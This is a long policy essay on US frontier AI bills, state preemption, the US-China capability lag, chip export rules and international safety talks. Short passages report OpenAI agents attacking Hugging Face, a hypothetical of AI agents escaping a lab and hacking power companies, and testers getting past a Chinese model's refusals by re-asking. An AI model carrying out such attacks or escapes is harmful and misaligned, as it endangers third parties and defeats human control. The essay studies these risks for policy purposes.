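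- The government could publish a hazard scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the ones America uses for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Each level would have its own required safeguards.
- The government could license everyone. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would make every AI company get a charter, with Congress itself approving those worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear how many thousands of businesses would need one.

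If a law covers models based on their capabilities, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A lab that doesn't want to be covered could test badly or not at all. To prevent this, lawmakers could require an outsider to run a short screening test on any model above a low compute threshold, and use the result to decide which duties apply. In the example, an outsider would screen the foreign developer's model, and the developer would need the heavier safeguards only if the model turned out to be dangerous. This would cost more than a size threshold and depends on screening tests that work, but it would come much closer to covering the companies people are worried about.

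### The suspension of June 2026

The American government has already restricted a frontier lab's models without any of these bills. CNA reported that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Boak described a temporary ban on one of the company's more advanced models, so the accounts disagree about whether more than one model was affected.

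CNA's version is probably the better guide because it gives the month and length of the suspension. But CNA doesn't report which legal power the government used or what danger prompted it, and nobody can judge whether the suspension was justified without those facts. The White House's request that Anthropic limit access to Mythos seems to have been a separate and milder step, which Anthropic could at least in principle have refused.

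On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that invited labs to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. According to *AI: The Washington Report*, the order expressly said that it didn't authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet one company had to take its models offline that same month.

The suspension shows that the government can act against an AI developer without a safety law. But it left Anthropic's rivals free to carry on, and perhaps to pick up some of its customers. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous or the company was out of favour with the administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February. That ban doesn't prove the June decision was a punishment, but without a published standard the government can't easily show that it wasn't.

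The FRONTIER Act would improve on this. The Commerce Secretary would have to tell the company what was wrong and what would get the order lifted, send a copy to Congress within three days, and publish any final order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still be able to suspend a model on other grounds, such as a trade rule, without following the procedure. Anthropic's draft would similarly bar other agencies from suspending models.

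The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says that recent federal and Californian proposals don't specify what evidence would be enough to justify a shutdown. Specifying it in advance would make it easier to treat labs with the same problem the same way.

### A minimum or a maximum

Preemption determines whether a federal law sets the minimum a lab must do or the maximum a state can require. The bill that became the FRONTIER Act started out close to setting a maximum. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years while leaving laws about their use alone, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)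 warned that the displaced laws could include all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state laws.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the June draft and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to Capitol Releases. The FRONTIER Act would now displace state rules on only three subjects, all related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. But the state frontier laws deal mostly with those three subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The new version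 also makes the preemption permanent.

The FRONTIER Act would create two gaps. First, its federal duties start at $10^{26}$ operations, but its preemption clause covers state rules for any company that builds or owns an AI model. Suppose California decided that the hypothetical foreign developer was dangerous and lowered the state's threshold to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The Act would stop California from applying its transparency rules to that company and would put no federal duty in their place.

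The second gap is in timing. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin as soon as the bill became law. But large developers would have a year before they needed a federal safety framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports. For some months, the leading labs might face weaker requirements than they do now. Courts might avoid this by reading the clause, which forbids "new substantive obligations", as leaving existing state laws alone, but the sponsors state a different intent in their summary. Congress could fix both gaps by matching the preemption clause to the federal thresholds and start dates.

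*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November so that it would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. This would make the federal law a minimum and largely solve the problem of gaps. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

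Anthropic's position on state laws is less clear. In June the company argued that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law, CNA reported, but its October draft would override some state laws, including Californian ones. Those positions are compatible if the draft counts as a strong federal law, but they are harder to reconcile with Amodei's support in November for a federal minimum that states may exceed.

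### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for an AI safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to survive a veto.

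Winning over four Republican senators seems quite achievable. Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have all pushed for action on AI, and Wiblin says that almost 80% of Republican voters want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Winning over eleven is much harder, especially for a bill that the president says would give China the lead, so the most useful question about any bill is whether Trump would sign it.

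Trump might sign a bill that gave companies a single national standard. His administration has complained about fifty different rulebooks, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would partly deal with that. The bill would also give its emergency power to his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, but Democrats may not want him to have it. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about chip exports. Trahan's revision would probably win over more Democrats but lose the feature most likely to interest Trump.

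The two parties will find it hard to reach a deal, because full preemption of state laws would lose Democratic votes and a federal minimum that states can exceed would give the White House little reason to agree. Lawmakers still hadn't settled the issue in early December, according to AP, and had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. The White House's legislative framework from March covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so it gives negotiators little to build on for catastrophic risk.

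Any current bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the pieces of the wider AI package could be combined in time for a December vote.

Some parts of the bills have a better chance of passing on their own. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the big labs and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" (a tested ability to shut a system down) may have enough votes to override a veto. He is more confident about requiring labs to protect their models from Chinese theft. Congress could also attach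 measures like these to a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the one that funds the armed forces.

Incident reporting is probably the safety duty most likely to become law, since it requires little of the labs and recent incidents have shown the need for it. It would give the government better information about all the labs at once, but it wouldn't set a minimum level of safety. A power to block releases or a limit on the speed of development seems much less likely to pass while Trump can veto it.

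States may act before the federal government does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and any of them could copy Illinois's audits or California's disclosure rules. Each new state law would make a single federal standard more valuable to the labs, which might then accept stricter rules to get one.

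## Would rules in one country hand the lead to another?

Trump resists a binding rule mainly because it could put China ahead. Whether a rule would do that depends mostly on how large the American lead is and how much of it the rule would use up.

### How far ahead the American labs are

Reports that China has caught up usually compare test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models, a figure from Stanford's annual AI Index. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The gap can also be measured by how long ago an American lab had a model as good as China's best model now, which is usually about half a year.

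A small gap in scores can hide a large gap in ability, because strong models all do well on easy tests. CAISI (2026), the federal testing body, found this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On one set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test that involved rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

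To combine its tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability $\theta$ and each task as a question with difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance, which is hard to call parity.

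CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the lag looked closer to two months, though the company's own technical paper put it at three to six, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones using Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover only hacking skills.

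| Estimate | Models that are behind | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight, from any country | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
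| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. On the other side, the newsletter Interconnects points out that a few tests, including a private one, greatly affect CAISI's result, and that both CAISI and Epoch run models in simple setups rather than the coding tools developers train them to use.

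All these lags measure how long China took to match earlier American models. They don't predict how long it will take to match today's best one, which could be longer if the leader has just made a big jump. AISI gives this warning about its own figure, because it compared the Chinese models with American ones from before the jump in hacking ability in April 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of writing attack code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

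The lead probably grew in the autumn. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported on 27 November that Anthropic's best model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Moonshot's best, and that the lag could reach nine months. The index had recently changed its method, which may explain part of the increase in the gap since October. Six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate for released models, but nobody outside the labs can measure the lead in unreleased ones.

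### Chips and the rule of November 2026

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Researchers estimate that this difference alone would put China about 13 months behind, twice the actual lag.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, although several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to it.

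Matching a capability also takes much less computation than reaching it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the computation needed to match an existing capability might fall twentyfold in the next year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would have enough to match the leader's model after about 11 months. This calculation is rough because one lab can't put a country's total computing power into one model.

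China depends heavily on American technology even for the chips it has. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. An analysis that Anthropic cited puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*. Anthropic has an interest in that argument because it wants tighter controls on its competitors, but the figures fit the lag in Chinese models.

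Until November, Chinese companies could get round the export controls by renting chips abroad. Nvidia couldn't sell them its best chips, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them to the same companies. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model there and fly home with it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer.

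The department's rule, which was released on 16 November and took effect three days later, is meant to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the size at which California's SB 53 applies. A company can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, because the limit applies to their combined computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

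Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipments to six more countries that could serve as transit points, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. WilmerHale suggests that the department may have stretched its legal powers, since it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access.

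There are some early signs that the rule is having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases and that Asian data centres have spare capacity. But the rule had been in force for only eight days, so these reports can't show how much it will slow Chinese labs over a year.

A bigger lead would give American labs more time for safety work, but only if someone is willing to use it for that. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. She argues that people keep finding new reasons to fear that China is winning, such as its electricity supply, even though China lacks the advanced chips it would need to build frontier models with that electricity. If no lead is ever big enough, people can always oppose limits on speed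 by saying that the US must get further ahead first.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose the American lead is four months, near the bottom of the measured range, and a new law makes American labs wait 30 days for tests before each release. Every model then comes out a month late. The lead in released models falls to three months but doesn't keep shrinking, because the labs can train the next model while officials test the last one. The lead inside the labs doesn't change. A Chinese lab that distils American models would also have to wait another month for each one, so the lead in released models would probably shrink by less than a month.

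A slower pace of development has a different effect, because the losses accumulate. If American labs go 20% slower and China's pace doesn't change, the lead after $t$ months is

$$L(t) = 4 - 0.2t$$

The lead reaches zero after 20 months. A seven-month lead would last 35 months, so the disagreement over how to measure the lead matters a lot for this kind of rule.

Amodei's proposed wait would also recur, because each new model would have to go through it before helping to build the next one. Suppose a lab normally produces a new generation every six months and makes no progress on the next one during a 60-day wait. Each generation would then take eight months. The lab would lose two months of its lead each time, so a four-month lead would last for two generations, or 16 months. This is a worst case, since staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

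These calculations assume that China's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese labs partly rely on copying American models, they will have less to copy as the gap closes. Let the American labs' original pace be 1, and let $a$ be the pace Chinese labs could manage through their own work alone. Suppose copying makes up the difference when the lead is four months, and contributes proportionally less as the lead shrinks. China's pace is then $a + (1-a)L/4$. If American labs slow to 0.8, the lead changes each month by

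$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 0.8 - a - \frac{(1-a)L}{4}$$

| China's pace without copying ($a$) | Lead after 20 months | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | China overtakes after 20 months |
| 0.9 | 0.9 months | China overtakes after about 28 months |
| 0.8 | 1.5 months | The lead shrinks towards zero, but China doesn't overtake |
| 0.6 | 2.3 months | The lead settles at 2 months |

In this model, China takes the lead only if its labs could progress faster on their own than American labs do under the rule. Nobody knows the real value of $a$. The importance of distillation suggests it is well below 1, and the chip shortage should also hold it down. It could rise, though, if Chinese labs moved researchers from copying to original work once American progress slowed.

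A rule could also lengthen the lead. If distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a security standard that cut distillation's benefit by a third would add about two months to the lead, more than a 30-day test would take away. Requirements to protect a model's parameters from theft would also help, because a Chinese lab that steals an American model catches up immediately. Concern about competition is therefore a reason to support at least the security part of a safety floor.

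### What China requires of its own developers

Trump says Chinese companies face no similar limits. He is wrong about what their chatbots may say, but mostly right about catastrophic risks.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Companies that offer these services to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and keep their models from producing banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this lets the government block a chatbot before launch, a power California doesn't have under SB 53.

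The technical standard behind the assessment, first issued in 2024, requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Most of the risks concern politics, discrimination, commercial violations and people's personal rights, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

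The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without going through the assessment. A separate rule has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and a change to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 committed the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. Neither limits the capabilities of frontier models.

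China's documents on frontier safety go further, but they are mostly voluntary:

- In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers and protect them against attack.
- In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a risk management framework. It sets warning levels and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
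- In September 2025 a standards committee published the second version of a national AI Safety Governance Framework. It discusses models that escape human control or help people build weapons, and warns that open-weight models can spread these dangers. It has no penalties.

The government enforces the content rules seriously. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 3,500 AI products for offences such as deepfakes and missing labels. Signs of enforcement on catastrophic risks are much harder to find. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attack code, and AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals just by asking again. The *AI Safety Index* also gave DeepSeek an F.

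An American frontier law would impose duties that Chinese labs don't currently have. But if the law mainly required tests and reports, the difference would be smaller than the competition argument implies, because Chinese companies already do a good deal of compliance work before launching a product. China could also fairly easily add a test for hacking or biological weapons to its existing assessment, though it might not choose to.

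### What the lead is worth

The last claim in the competition argument is that staying ahead makes a country safer, even if it gives up regulation to do so. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false assumptions.

One assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that a country would be giving up permanent safety for a temporary advantage. His figures compare scores, which can exaggerate how close the models are. Measured in time, American labs have stayed ahead since 2023, though never by much more than a year. He is right that individual capabilities spread quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the newest open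 models could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

Another assumption is that regulation greatly slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". This reply is plausible for well-written minimum safety standards, but it doesn't work for limits on the pace of development, which are meant to slow it.

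The remaining assumption is that the benefits of speed outweigh the dangers. Abiri thinks a race without rules produces tools for disinformation and hacking in the near term, then spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and finally leads countries to deploy systems they can't control. A country can't protect itself from these dangers by coming first, because its own models can cause the harm and other people can soon copy them. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this point, since the agents involved belonged to the American company with the most to gain from the lead.

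The best answer to Abiri is that a short lead can still matter a lot. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. AISI points out that if closed American models learn to find software flaws several months before open-weight ones do, defenders can use them to fix the flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. The lead could also grow by itself. CFR notes that American labs are using AI to speed up work on their next models, so a country that is six months ahead when that process accelerates might be much further ahead a year later.

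This is a good argument for keeping some lead, and it weakens Abiri's claim that speed brings no security. But it doesn't justify giving up regulation to get the biggest lead possible. Defenders benefit from a head start only if labs give them early access to the model and keep it from attackers in the meantime. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a loss of control at an American lab would also become more dangerous just when the lead was most valuable. In that case, the sensible policy would be to use part of the lead for safety work and protect the rest, which is close to what Amodei proposes.

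### How banks got a common floor

Governments have faced this conflict between safety and competition before. After several Latin American countries stopped repaying their debts in the early 1980s, Congress told American regulators to make banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Capital is expensive, and American banks complained that Japanese banks could undercut them by holding less of it.

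The United States kept its stricter policy and tried to get other countries to adopt it. In January 1987 American and British regulators jointly proposed a common standard. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, so Japan had a strong reason to join. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of banking officials from a dozen rich countries, published an agreement that covered all those countries. One of its stated aims was to reduce unfair competition between international banks.

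The agreement required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets by the end of 1992, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company, but only $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which counted half. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, although only the committee's members had negotiated it.

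The shared rules weren't completely equal, because Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. Much of that capital disappeared when the Tokyo stock market crashed. Still, the United States didn't have to choose permanently between safer banks and competitive ones, because it acted first at home and then used access to its market to get other countries to follow.

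An international agreement like the one on bank capital would be much harder to reach for AI. Regulators could calculate a capital ratio from a bank's accounts, but there is no comparable number for how dangerous a model is, and a lab can keep a training run secret. The United States and Japan were also allies, and neither government thought its banks might give it a decisive military advantage.

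The United States has less commercial leverage too. Chinese labs give away many of their best models and earn much less than American labs, so losing American customers would probably hurt them less than exclusion from New York would have hurt a Japanese bank. They do need American chips, so Washington could offer export licences to Chinese companies that met a common safety standard. But it currently uses those licences to keep China behind, and Beijing would have little reason to accept the standard if it expected to be denied the chips anyway.

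## International talks on frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Governments have been discussing the dangers of frontier AI since 2023 without producing anything like the Basel agreement on bank capital. Talks of this kind can have four sorts of result:

- a duty, which a government or company breaks a law or treaty by ignoring;
- a shared method for testing models or measuring their risks;
- a channel through which officials can warn each other about an incident;
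- a statement of what governments believe or intend.

By early December 2026, governments had signed many statements, tested some models together and agreed to set up one channel. Outside the EU, which has its own legislature and courts, they hadn't agreed on a safety duty for frontier labs.

### Four summits

| Summit | Signed the main text | United States | China | What the text did about frontier safety |
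|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Described the danger |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Didn't sign | Promised work on shared danger thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Very little |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Very little |

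At the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, the attending governments declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to identify shared risks and write policies to address them, but each government remained free to choose its own policies. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

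In Seoul, ministers said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that greatly helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The sixteen companies that made commitments in Seoul were each free to set their own thresholds, so shared ones could have been a real step towards a common rule. But the Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds.

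France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave much of the agenda to investment, jobs, energy use and public access to AI. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, and its vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain refused for almost the opposite reason, complaining that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. India's AI Impact Summit then focused on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries.

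The host chose the agenda each time, and most countries don't have a frontier lab. A government without one can easily see getting access to AI as more urgent than regulating how a few foreign companies train it. But the shift away from safety can't fully explain the lack of a binding rule, since the Bletchley meeting was almost entirely about safety and didn't produce one either. Bletchley did show that the United States and China would sign the same frank description of the danger, at least when signing committed them to very little.

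### Testing together

The most practical result of the summits is a group of government testing bodies. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting. By November 2024 there was an international network with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open-weight models on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025, members tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking.

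A common rule would need something like this shared method, because two regulators who test differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But the network can't make a lab hand over a model, and it can't block the release of one that does badly. The British and American institutes have gone furthest. They jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, with the companies' permission, and assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

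China wasn't among the network's founders. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The British and American institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names, but the institutes' work on Kimi K3 suggests that they still test for many of the same dangers.

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers. The second edition came out in February 2026.

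The International AI Safety Report gives negotiators a common account of the evidence, but by design it doesn't recommend policies. Independent experts control its text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. This lets Yoshua Bengio's team work faster and be blunter, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike because they never approved them.

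### The United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed two non-binding resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States has become hostile to the project, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the list of panel members.

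The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it can't adopt a rule that either of them opposes. Altman and Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September 2026 and warned that AI could endanger everyone, AP reported, but the briefing put no obligation on anyone.

Governments can write a binding treaty on AI when they want one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. However, the treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't set capability tests for frontier models or conditions for releasing them.

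### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. They met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

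In Beijing they proposed five "red lines". No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- greatly help someone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

At talks in Venice, participants suggested that national safety authorities agree on a minimum set of emergency preparations, including registering models and setting tripwires (warning signs that require a response). In Shanghai, participants asked governments to agree on red lines that each government could verify, and to require developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

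No government has to act on these statements, and the scientists had no way to penalise anyone. OpenAI's agents came close to the fourth line when they attacked Hugging Face, and may have crossed it, depending on how much damage counts as serious.

The dialogues' proposals may have had some influence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI included similar red lines in their 2025 framework, and Amodei's proposed law would restrict AI systems that build their successors. But people worried about the same dangers could have had these ideas independently. There is better evidence from the dialogues that Chinese and American experts can agree on what to forbid than that their proposals shaped later ones, so technical disagreement probably isn't the main obstacle to a common rule.

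### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them the previous November. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the UN should be the main forum for governing the technology. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint statement, and didn't hold a second round before Biden left office.

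Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was already US policy. The statement covered one military use of AI and did not affect how labs develop models, but it showed that the two leaders could agree on a specific limit when neither wanted to cross it.

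### The agreement of September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the signs beforehand weren't promising. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he also wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

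The two governments nevertheless announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) contains the American text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the version from China's State Council.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
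| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese passage still calls the technology AI, but this and the other differences in wording hardly matter because both governments describe the same dialogue and channel. Neither government promises to meet a safety standard or limit what its labs build.

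More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it's unclear what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit. That proposal would at least have been a starting point for a definition.

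Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, as cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said they held the first session in September. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* instead reported that the first talks would be in November. Both official texts refer to the "next" exchange, which fits the ministry's account better.

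Putting trade negotiators in charge has advantages. They are senior and have other reasons to keep meeting, whereas the 2024 talks stopped after one round. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so a dispute about either could delay work on safety. Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Those subjects need technical experts from both countries as well as trade negotiators.

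### What an incident channel could do

If AI agents escaped from an American lab and started breaking into Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might think the American government had ordered it. A quick warning from Washington could help the companies defend themselves and stop Beijing from retaliating. Both governments would benefit, however fiercely their labs compete.

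But governments can use the channel to share only what they know. No federal law requires an American lab to report an escape like this, and California usually gives a lab 15 days to tell the state, so Washington might learn about the attack from Beijing. An incident channel would work much better if each country also required its own labs to report incidents quickly.

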